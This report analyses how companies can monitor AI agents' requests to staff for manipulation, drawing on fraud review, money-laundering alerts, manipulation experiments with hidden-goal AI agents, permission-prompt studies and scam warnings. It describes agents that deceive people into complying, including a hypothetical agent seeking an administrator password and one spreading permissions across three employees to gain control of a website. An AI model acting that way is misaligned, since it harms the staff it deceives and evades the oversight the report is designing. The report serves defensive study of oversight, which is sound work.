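More reviewers helped in the fraud study. On the 2013 data, the adjusted score rose from 0.40 with 100 checks a day to 0.48 with 300. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra findings available for training, but part of it comes from how the score is calculated. Once investigators can check more cards than there are fraudulent ones, the adjusted score becomes the share of fraudulent cards found, which rises as they check more.

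Top-k review needs two changes before it suits agents' requests. First, a company that wants to hold suspicious requests has to decide on each one immediately, for example by using yesterday's hundredth-highest score as today's threshold. A bank can rank payments at the end of the day and still block the card against further fraud, but an employee may send a password within a minute. Second, the company should rank requests by p × L instead of p alone. A 1% chance of a preventable $20,000 loss is worth $200, while a 20% chance of a preventable $50 loss is worth $10. If the hundredth request on a quiet day is worth less than the $5 it costs to review, the reviewers should stop before they reach it.

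### How often people go along with a manipulative AI

The expected loss from a missed case is the chance that the person complies multiplied by the harm if they do. Experiments give some idea of that chance, though none tested an agent that asks colleagues for passwords.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed hypothetical choices with an AI agent. The choices were about either purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts, and each had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden motive, compared with 28% for a neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Both differences have an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.68, where 0.5 is conventionally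 medium and 0.8 large. The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36% for the financial scenarios, but only the figures in the results section fit that effect size.

A third group talked to an agent that had both a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. This agent was no more effective overall than the one with only the hidden goal, with harmful switches in 60% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones.

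Google DeepMind ran a much larger test with real money, though the sums were small. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to one with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

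The odds ratio in the table compares the first group with the card readers. A ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high, and an interval that includes 1 means there may have been no effect.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other investment fund | 65% | 62% | 35% | 3.4 (2.6–4.5) |
| Invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% | 1.5 (1.3–1.8) |
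| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | 1.3 (1.1–1.6) |
| Donated bonus money to a campaign | 15% | 15% | 12% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Switched to the other health supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1.2 (0.9–1.5) |

The AI changed people's preferences much more than what they did with their money. In finance, it raised the share who switched funds by 30 percentage points but the share who invested their bonus by only 10. Agents ask people to take actions, so the smaller effect may be the better guide.

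Whether to use the gap between groups or the whole percentage depends on what the review does. If the reviewer replaces a misleading request with an honest one, some people will still make the harmful choice, so only the gap measures what the review prevents. If the reviewer stops a request for a password that the agent should never have had, nobody sends the password, so the review prevents the whole percentage.

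Compliance at work could be higher than in either experiment, because employees have reason to trust their company's own agent and often want to get back to their work. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although nearly all of those prompts are presumably harmless. For planning, 50% compliance is a reasonable round figure, but a company should also try 10% and 90%.

The wording of a request is a poor guide to the likely loss. In the policy study, the model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its responses when instructed to and in 9% otherwise, yet it changed people's views about equally often in both cases. Akbulut and colleagues even found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. A detector that scores the most blatant wording highest might therefore send reviewers the requests that people were most likely to refuse anyway.

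### The cost of monitoring a million requests

In the example of one million requests a month, 100 of them manipulative, the monitor raises about 4,080 alerts, of which 83 are correct. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each alert, each alert costs $5 to review. Reviewing all of them takes about 340 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time people, and costs about $20,400, or about $246 for each manipulative request flagged.

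If half of the recipients would have complied and the reviewers stop every real case they see, the monitor pays for itself when the average harm is above about $490. This threshold falls to about $270 with 90% compliance and rises to about $2,500 with 10%. It also rises if tired reviewers let real cases through.

The next table shows how the break-even harm changes with the base rate and the cost of delay, with compliance at 50%. The cost of delay applies to every flagged request, including the harmless ones, because each flag stops the agent and may make a person wait.

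| Base rate | $5 review, no delay cost | $5 review, $5 delay | $5 review, $20 delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $58 | $120 | $290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $490 | $980 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $4,800 | $9,700 | $24,000 |

Suppose the average harm is $1,000. With no delay cost, the monitor pays for itself until the base rate falls below about 1 in 20,500. With a $5 delay cost, it barely breaks even at 1 in 10,000. With a $20 delay cost, it loses money at 1 in 10,000 but is still clearly worthwhile at 1 in 1,000. A company that doesn't know its base rate to within a factor of ten therefore can't be sure its monitor is worth running, unless the harm it guards against is large.

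The five-minute assumption may be optimistic, since a reviewer might have to read a ticket, a log and a web page. At twenty minutes, the break-even harm at 1 in 10,000 would be almost $2,000 even without any delay cost. If the detector also costs one cent per request, it adds $10,000 a month and raises the cost per manipulation flagged from $246 to about $366.

These averages can hide alerts that aren't worth raising. In the earlier split by risk, the higher-risk group produced 789 alerts and 69 real cases, or about $57 per case. The lower-risk group produced about 3,300 alerts and 14 real cases, or about $1,200 per case. A company that looked only at the overall average of $246 per case might keep paying to review the lower-risk group's alerts when it should drop that group or raise the group's threshold.

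The same check applies to any plan to lower the threshold. Anthropic's fast filter, used without the reasoning step, would catch about ten more cases a month in this example but raise about 81,000 more alerts. Those alerts would cost about $405,000, or roughly $39,000 for each additional case. That could be worth paying to catch requests for passwords to a payment system, but not for most other requests.

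Reviewers also need time for random samples of the requests that the monitor did not flag. Reviewing a sample of 10,000 at five minutes per request takes about 830 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing the month's alerts. Deng (2026) studied this trade-off in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, using simulated audits on three public data sets of financial crime. A score could lead to approval, review or blocking, and the system could act automatically only where enough recent audits supported doing so.

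Under the assumption that risks did not change over time, the system handled between 67% and 84% of cases automatically, while people reviewed between 24% and 46%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because people also audited some of the automatic decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually created more work than they saved. A request monitor will need to reserve part of its alert budget for similar audits, but Carcillo and colleagues found that using 5 of 100 daily checks on random payments lowered precision.

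### What too many alerts did in money-laundering control

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and regulators can penalise them for failing to, so a missed case costs them far more than a false alarm. This can lead banks to review many alerts for each one that law enforcement follows up. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If that share held for all the reports, about 1 alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

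The banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion complying with these laws and sanctions-related rules. That is about $150 per alert, though much of the money went on other work. Reports can take far longer than alerts. In a later survey by the same group, the average was 21.41 hours per report, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*.

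Baer (2017), in *Greg Baer Testimony*, told Congress that many reports are "defensive". A compliance officer who files a report has some protection if the customer turns out to be a criminal, and nobody measures whether the report was useful. Baer represented banks, which have an interest in lighter rules. Still, the number of reports has grown from almost two million a year then to 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Some of the growth may reflect more crime or better detection.

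The economist Előd Takáts modelled the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In the model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is. The government can investigate only some transactions and uses the bank's reports to choose them. The bank pays a fine for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting a harmless one.

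A moderate fine gives the bank a reason to look for crime and report it. As the fine increases, the bank also reports transactions it considers only slightly suspicious. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything. The government then can't tell which transactions the bank suspects, so it learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts therefore proposed lower fines and a fee for each report.

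The cost rule leads to the same result if L is a fine. In the million-request example, about 1 in 59,000 of the requests that the monitor passes is manipulative. If a company faced a fine of more than about $290,000 for each missed case, it would spend less by having people read all of those requests too, at $5 each, than by paying the fines. The reading would take about 83,000 hours a month.

Whether liability for AI manipulation would have this effect depends largely on who reads the alerts. A company whose own staff read them has a reason to keep the number down. But a developer that sells agents to other companies could attach a warning to every request and leave the customer to work out which ones matter. The developer could then show that it had warned users, who would see thousands of warnings and soon stop reading them. A court or regulator could reduce the incentive to do this by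 giving no credit for warnings that appear on nearly everything. A contract could apply Takáts's reporting fee by making the developer pay the customer for each false alarm.

Heavy liability can also lead companies to withdraw. *Testimony of Greg Baer* reports that banks left regions and types of business that regulators considered high risk. AI developers might similarly stop agents from contacting the public or handling payments. That would prevent some manipulation but also take away services that most people use without harm.

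However, a low follow-up rate doesn't prove that most reports are useless. The Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measure how they use the reports but don't consistently share the results, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* adds that industry representatives want more feedback. Investigators can also search the reports without contacting the bank, so banks may know only about the inquiries that reach them.

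The ABA Banking Journal also reports that more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing, which could be a suspicious activity report or a routine report of a large cash transaction. The figure doesn't show whether a filing started an investigation or turned up during it. Institutions filed about 25 million of these reports in a single year, so many suspects would have had one anyway.

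A weak signal can still be useful later, as the three permissions that Priya, Tom and Ana granted showed. A company can keep low-scoring requests in a searchable log, which costs little, and send alerts only for requests worth five minutes of someone's time.

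## Reviewing alerts without exhausting the reviewers

The break-even figures assumed that reviewers stop every real case the monitor shows them. Experiments suggest that people miss many of the dangers they are asked to look for, and miss a larger share when the dangers are rare.

Both the recipient and a reviewer may examine the same request. The recipient is the person the agent asks, such as the engineer who gets the message about the administrator password. The reviewer's job is to check the requests that the monitor flags. Recipients are busy with their own work and usually want the agent to continue with its task. Reviewers have the ticket and the log in front of them and gain nothing by approving the request. In the example of a million requests a month, only 1 in 10,000 of the requests that recipients receive is manipulative, compared with about 1 in 49 of those that reviewers check.

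Most experiments with AI agents have tested people in the recipient's position, so a trained reviewer might do better. One person can also hold both roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that someone using an agent must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step the agent takes is safe.

### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

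The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

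The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, so asking users to approve those commands as well would have added very little protection.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

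The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing in a disaster. Each saw only one dangerous command, so we learn little about whether someone who misses one would catch the next. The results for commands also may not apply to persuasive requests, because a good excuse might fool more people, or plain English might be easier to judge than code. And Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default.

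Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3%, the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse prompts, they were only about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a routine one.

Users' 97% approval rate is consistent with inattentive approval but doesn't prove it, since most prompts are presumably harmless. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

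Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model labeled 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the classifier sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

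In a browser game where people approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, players missed a third of the threats on average, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

The players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Wauters warns that threats are far rarer in daily work. The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat.

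| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Reading the file that holds cloud login keys | 35.0% |

Requests that go beyond the task are the most similar to those a request monitor has to catch, and players missed them three times as often as they missed obviously destructive ones.

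The command players missed most often looked like a routine analysis of the project's code but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's log, displayed just above the prompt, included the script. They missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

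Caution also led players to block harmless commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. Players blocked a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time. An office where people refused a fifth of harmless requests would soon stop using agents.

### Why people miss rare cases

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

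When targets are much rarer, people can miss most of them. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read breast scans, once with cancer as rare as in ordinary screening and once with cancer common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the first setting and 12% of the same cancers in the second, so the cancers' difficulty can't explain the difference.

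One cause is that people demand more evidence when they expect a target to be rare. This can be a sensible response. Suppose a share b of alerts is real, a wrong stop costs F and a missed case costs M. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down should stop a request when the evidence in the file favours manipulation by more than this ratio:

(1 − b) / b × F / M

If half of the alerts are real and both mistakes are equally harmful, the ratio is 1. If only 1 alert in 49 is real, the ratio rises to 48, so the reviewer should let many suspicious requests through. But if, at that same rate, a missed case does 100 times as much harm as a wrong stop, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and the reviewer should stop a request even when the evidence in the file slightly favours innocence. A company should therefore tell reviewers how harmful each mistake is, because otherwise they may treat the two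 as equal.

People may also stop looking too soon or stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter on 1,420 screens and asked them after a quarter of the screens whether their minds had been on the task. People missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the increase.

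Checking an agent's claim against a log is more like checking a face against an identity card than finding a letter on a screen. *You shall not pass* reports that people accepted more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare.

If the effect also applies to requests, a monitor helps by making real cases more common in the reviewers' queue than among all requests. Reducing false alarms could therefore make reviewers more accurate as well as less busy. The cost calculations left out this possible gain in accuracy.

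### What security analysts mean by a false alarm

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch a company's computers for break-ins, already work with queues like this. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and 2 disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's description of the alarms at their centre, not a measurement. Another practitioner said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and a third said 50 in 200.

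Yang, Iyer and Wang counted 115 million alerts at one centre over four years, during which it recorded 11 successful attacks. That is about one attack for every ten million alerts, although a single attack can set off many alerts and analysts would not have read every alert.

Many of the "false" alarms in the interviews came from detectors that had worked correctly. Analysts called these alarms benign triggers, meaning that the alarm's condition was met for an innocent reason. One company sold a type of table whose name resembled a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Analysts elsewhere investigated a surge of unusual traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

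Agents' requests will produce benign triggers too. Suppose a monitor flags the migration agent for requesting access that its ticket does not allow, and the reviewer finds that a manager approved the access in a meeting. The company should get managers to record such approvals in the ticket rather than loosen the detector, because the next request like this might not have been approved. Reviewers need separate labels for alerts where the detector was wrong and alerts where it was right but the request was harmless.

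Alahmadi and colleagues warn that too many alarms can make analysts distrust the next one. They cite the 2013 theft of customer card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody acted on it. This is one case with several possible causes, and interviews can't show how many more attacks a tired analyst misses.

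### How much fraud do professional analysts catch?

No one seems to have published measurements of how accurately bank investigators judge alerts. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, has to assume how they perform. Its simulated analysts take a median of six minutes per case, a figure for which it lists "no public source". They refuse 85% of flagged payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those in which a fraudster has deceived the customer, because in those cases the victim authorised the payment.

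The nearest direct evidence comes from *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues. Three professional fraud analysts at a large online merchant reviewed real past payments, 15% of which were fraudulent, as in their normal queue. They could approve a payment, reject it or send it to a senior colleague. Each row below covers 500 payments.

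| What the analysts saw | Fraud rejected | Legitimate payments rejected | Average time | Sent to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 49% | 19% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
| Details and the model's risk score | 49% | 12% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Details, score and an explanation of the score | 38% | 11% | 67 seconds | 3.2% |
| Details, score and a randomly chosen "explanation" | 39% | 10% | 56 seconds | 1.2% |

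The score made the analysts faster without helping them reject more fraud. Some of the extra speed may have come from practice, since they worked without the score first. The explanation in the third row, one of three kinds tested, listed the six features that most affected the score. Real explanations made the analysts more confident but no more accurate. The lower fraud figures in the last two rows could be due to chance.

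An earlier experiment with the same three analysts gave a different result. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a set of payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the payment details, and adding the score made them faster but less accurate. In the later study, the score improved overall accuracy, mainly because the analysts rejected fewer legitimate payments. Both studies had only three analysts, and the share of fraud differed between them, so neither settles whether reviewers should see the score.

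If a request monitor's reviewers performed as these analysts did with the score, they would stop about 41 of the 83 manipulative requests flagged each month and wrongly stop about 480 honest ones. The average harm needed for the monitor to break even would rise from about $490 to about $1,000. Reviewers may do better than this, because the merchant's software had already decided most of the clear cases and left the analysts with the doubtful ones.

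### Designing the review queue

The best-supported way to avoid exhausting reviewers is to ask them fewer questions. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, and a classifier can handle many routine decisions. But the company should choose which questions to drop, because users often write rules that allow almost everything when they choose. Software could decide on reversible actions within the task, leaving people to judge requests for passwords, payments and lasting permissions.

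An agent can combine related small requests into one plan. In the website example, it could have given one person a plan listing all three permissions, and that person might have noticed the combination that Priya, Tom and Ana each missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions in batches, but they did not test this.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but they may reject many of them because they want the work done differently. Nobody has shown that users notice more manipulation when they review a plan. They could also miss one dangerous step among twenty routine ones in a long plan, so requests that could do severe damage should still appear separately.

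When an alert reaches a reviewer, the screen should show each of the agent's claims beside the record that supports or contradicts it, as in the earlier table for the migration request. The browser game suggests that putting the evidence nearby isn't enough, since most players approved a harmful script that they could have read just above the prompt. A side-by-side display might work better, but this is untested. The fraud analysts asked for a screen that directed them to the relevant information, but their experience with explanations shows that an addition that looks helpful can slow reviewers down and make them more confident without improving their decisions.

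Reviewers could also record a first opinion before they see the monitor's score. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this to keep people from anchoring on the machine's answer. This step would take back some of the time the score saves, so it makes most sense for severe cases.

#### Shifts and second readers

Limiting the hours people spend on alerts may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 loan applications at a major bank. Credit officers approved fewer loans around midday than early or late in the day. The researchers estimated that the bank would have brought in an extra $509,023 in one month if officers had approved loans at the early-morning rate all day. They interpret the dip as tired officers falling back on the easier decision, which was rejecting the loan.

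*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* used records of nurses who assessed how urgently callers needed care. The nurses gave more calls the highest urgency rating later in the day, but different kinds of people may call at night. The researchers therefore looked at periods when shifts overlapped and calls went to fresh or tired nurses more or less by chance. They found no evidence of decision fatigue.

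Neither study supports a particular daily limit on reviewing hours. In the million-request example, the alerts take about 340 hours a month to review. If each person reviewed alerts for at most four hours a day, 20 days a month, the company would need five reviewers instead of two, each with other work for the rest of the day. Before setting such a limit, the company should check whether its own reviewers get worse as the day goes on.

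Adding a second reader for severe cases may help less than expected, because people tend to miss the same things. Two readers who each caught 49% of manipulative requests would together catch 74% only if their mistakes were independent. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which two searchers missed about as many rare targets as the better of the two did alone, though other researchers have found some benefit.

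A second reader will probably help more by working differently from the first. The first could judge the message against the log, and the second could ask the person who set the task what the agent needed, without seeing the first verdict. The merchant's analysts could similarly turn to a senior colleague, who could do further research or contact the customer. Amarasinghe et al. assumed that this colleague always reached the right answer in ten minutes, so their study doesn't show how well such a second review works.

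#### Planted cases to hold attention

Planted cases, which are made-up manipulative requests mixed into the queue, can counter the effect of rarity by making realistic cases more common. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

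*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from spreading planted targets through the task. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter that appeared on 10% of 250 screens. Adding planted targets, with feedback after each answer, helped the students find more of the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones.

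Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared planted targets with a second reader in a simulation of breast screening, keeping the workload equal. With planted targets, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets. The groups were small, with 13 or 14 initial observers in each condition.

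In an alert queue, catching more real cases may be worth more false alarms when a missed case does a lot of damage. But matching the experiments would take a lot of planted cases. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, about a quarter of the screens contained a target, including planted targets. To reach a quarter in the example, a company would have to add about 1,250 planted cases to the month's 4,083 alerts. At $5 each, these would add about $6,250, or 31%, to the cost of reviewing the alerts. Reaching a tenth would take about 360 planted cases and cost $1,800, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

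The company can tell reviewers that it plants cases, since Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets. The planted cases need to vary. If every one is a request for a password with an invented deadline, reviewers may get better at spotting those requests without getting better at noticing three individually reasonable permissions that together give control of a website.

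## Warning, delaying, blocking or asking a second person

Once a monitor flags a request, the company has to decide how to respond. Blocking a manipulative request for a password prevents the harm, but an employee who only gets a warning may send it anyway. Stronger responses prevent more harm but also cause more trouble when the alarm is false.

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
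|---|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing immediately, though investigators can connect the request with later ones | Storage, and some loss of privacy |
| Warn the recipient | Harm from people who heed the warning | Reading time, some refusals of honest requests, less attention to the next warning |
| Delay the request | Hasty answers, and whatever a reviewer catches in the meantime | The agent waits, and perhaps a colleague does too |
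| Require confirmation by another route or person | Impersonation, and deception of a single person | A second person's time |
| Return the request to the agent | The request in its current form | Another attempt by the agent |
| Block the request | Any answer to it | The task may fail, or someone has to appeal |
| Stop the agent | Everything the agent would have done next | All of the agent's unfinished work |

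The responses are ordered by how much they interfere with the request, which can differ from how much they burden people. Returning a request to the agent can burden people less than delaying it, because nobody has to wait or read anything.

Much of the evidence comes from authorised payment scams, in which the bank asks the deceived customer to confirm the payment. In Commonwealth Bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention*, the bank's head of fraud says that by the time of payment "the deception has already been successful".

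### What scam warnings achieve

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings on about 9,000 UK adults using an imitation banking app. Each person decided whether to pay a kitchen builder's invoice, a laptop seller on Facebook Marketplace and a tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Some versions of the app showed warnings only for payments that looked risky, and some added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.

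| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app with typical warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Warnings only for risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Extra buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Extra buttons, and warnings only for risky payments | 4% | 50% |

Most of the reduction in fraudulent payments came from the buttons. People may suspect something is wrong but need an easy way to back out. Messages about how much money the customer could lose cut fraudulent payments by only 18%, and they stopped working when the fraud was the third payment instead of the first. When the fraud came third, the combination in the last row still reduced fraudulent payments from 18% to 1%. A warning about an agent's request could similarly have buttons for refusing, answering later and asking the security team.

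These participants knew that some payments might be fraudulent, and no scammer was urging them to pay. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, tested warnings on real customers of the Chinese payment service Alipay. When Alipay's software flagged a payment as risky, the customer saw either the existing warning or one of two new ones. The more direct of the new warnings said the payment was highly likely to be deceptive, described how scammers use fake identities, and said the money would be hard to recover.

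With the existing warning, 0.24% of the flagged payments were fraudulent and went through. The rate was 0.13% with the more direct warning and 0.17% with the other. The paper gives no unit for these rates, but percentages fit its significance tests. The rates imply reductions of 46% and 29%, but the paper reports 62% and 46%.

The new warnings also deterred more harmless payments. Customers continued with 90.4% of harmless payments after seeing the more direct warning, down from 94.6% with the old one. For every 10,000 warnings, the more direct version prevented about 11 more frauds and deterred about 420 more harmless payments, or 38 for each extra fraud prevented. Some of the deterred customers may have paid later.

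The ratio would be better if a larger share of the monitor's alerts were correct. In the example of a million requests a month, the monitor flags 83 manipulative requests and 4,000 harmless ones. If half of the recipients would comply without a warning, a warning with the same effects would prevent about 19 harmful answers and deter about 170 honest ones, or about 9 honest answers deterred for each harmful one prevented.

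Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments* reports that customers of National Australia Bank abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in two months after seeing warnings. This total doesn't show the trade-off between stopping scams and stopping honest payments, because it could include many honest payments.

Wen and colleagues also interviewed 17 scam victims. About half had seen a warning while paying, and two had asked the scammer about it. The UK consumer group Which? found that scammers coach victims on how to get past the bank's warnings. An employee who sees a warning about an agent's request may well ask the agent whether the request is genuine, and the agent will probably repeat its original reason. The warning should therefore include the evidence, such as the database record showing that the read-only account can export the data, and name a person to ask.

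A single warning may also fail to protect someone through a long deception. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared 30 people who received one warning during a scripted phone scam with 30 who received none. The warned group was slightly more suspicious on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect.

### When the victim can lift the block

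In December 2023, the UK bank Santander began asking customers who were paying for something on Facebook Marketplace whether they had seen the item in person. If they said no, the bank stopped the payment, but they could go back and change their answer. Santander's *Over 1,800 customers saved from potential Facebook Marketplace scams* gives the results for the first five months:

| What the customer answered | Customers | Later reported a scam |
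|---|---|---|
| Had seen the item | 35,588 | About 0.5% |
| Had not seen it, then changed the answer and paid | 7,950 | About 3% |
| Had not seen it, and did not pay | 1,899 | Not applicable |

The question identified riskier payments, since customers who changed their answer were about six times as likely to report a scam as those who had said yes from the start. But 81% of the customers the bank first stopped went on to pay. Some may have gone to look at the item in the meantime, and others presumably just wanted to get past the question.

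Santander's headline also overstates the benefit. If 3% of the 1,899 abandoned purchases were scams, the block prevented about 60 scams and stopped about 1,840 legitimate purchases. The number of scams could be higher, because the customers who gave up may have had better reasons for doubt.

If the recipient can lift a block by answering a question, the block is little more than a warning. To find out whether the migration really needs the administrator password, the monitor should ask the person who set the task or check the database's list of account rights, rather than ask the database engineer who received the request.

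A second person can also be misled if they hear only the first person's account, so they should see the agent's exact words and the relevant records. In the website example, the best choice would be someone who understands the whole publishing process.

### Checking the payee and delaying the payment

UK banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. It can expose a scam that redirects a payment away from the intended recipient, but not one in which the intended recipient is the scammer. Redirection scams have declined since 2020, which is consistent with the checks working, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much the checks contributed.

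An identity check is useless against a company's own agent, but checking the payee can still help when the agent asks for a payment. If the agent gives new bank details for a supplier, the accounts department can compare them with the supplier's record and phone the supplier at the number in that record, not one from the agent's message.

Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Again, there seem to be no published results that isolate the effect of these delays. The fall in scam losses reported in Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* doesn't show whether the delays work, because the rules that made banks refund victims began in the same month.

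In a vendor's survey reported by Finextra, 75% of UK adults doubted that delays of up to 72 hours were an effective way to prevent fraud, and only a third said they read their bank's warnings before paying. The survey recorded people's opinions and did not measure whether delays or warnings prevent fraud.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) argues that slowing a payment gives the customer time to reconsider, but that slowing legitimate payments has drawbacks for everyone. It favours fewer warnings, aimed at high-risk payments, partly because people start to ignore warnings they see all the time.

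For agents' requests, a much shorter delay could be enough. In the migration example, the engineer sent the password 40 seconds after receiving the message, so a five-minute review that began on delivery would have finished too late. Holding the message for ten minutes would have given the reviewer time to check the log. The company should also hold the agent's follow-up messages, or the agent could use the delay to keep trying to persuade the engineer.

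### Overriding people who insist they are not victims

Singapore goes further than warnings and delays by letting the police order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, even at a branch counter. This power comes from the Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) describes the original bill, which was aimed at "stubborn scam victims" who deny they are being scammed despite the evidence.

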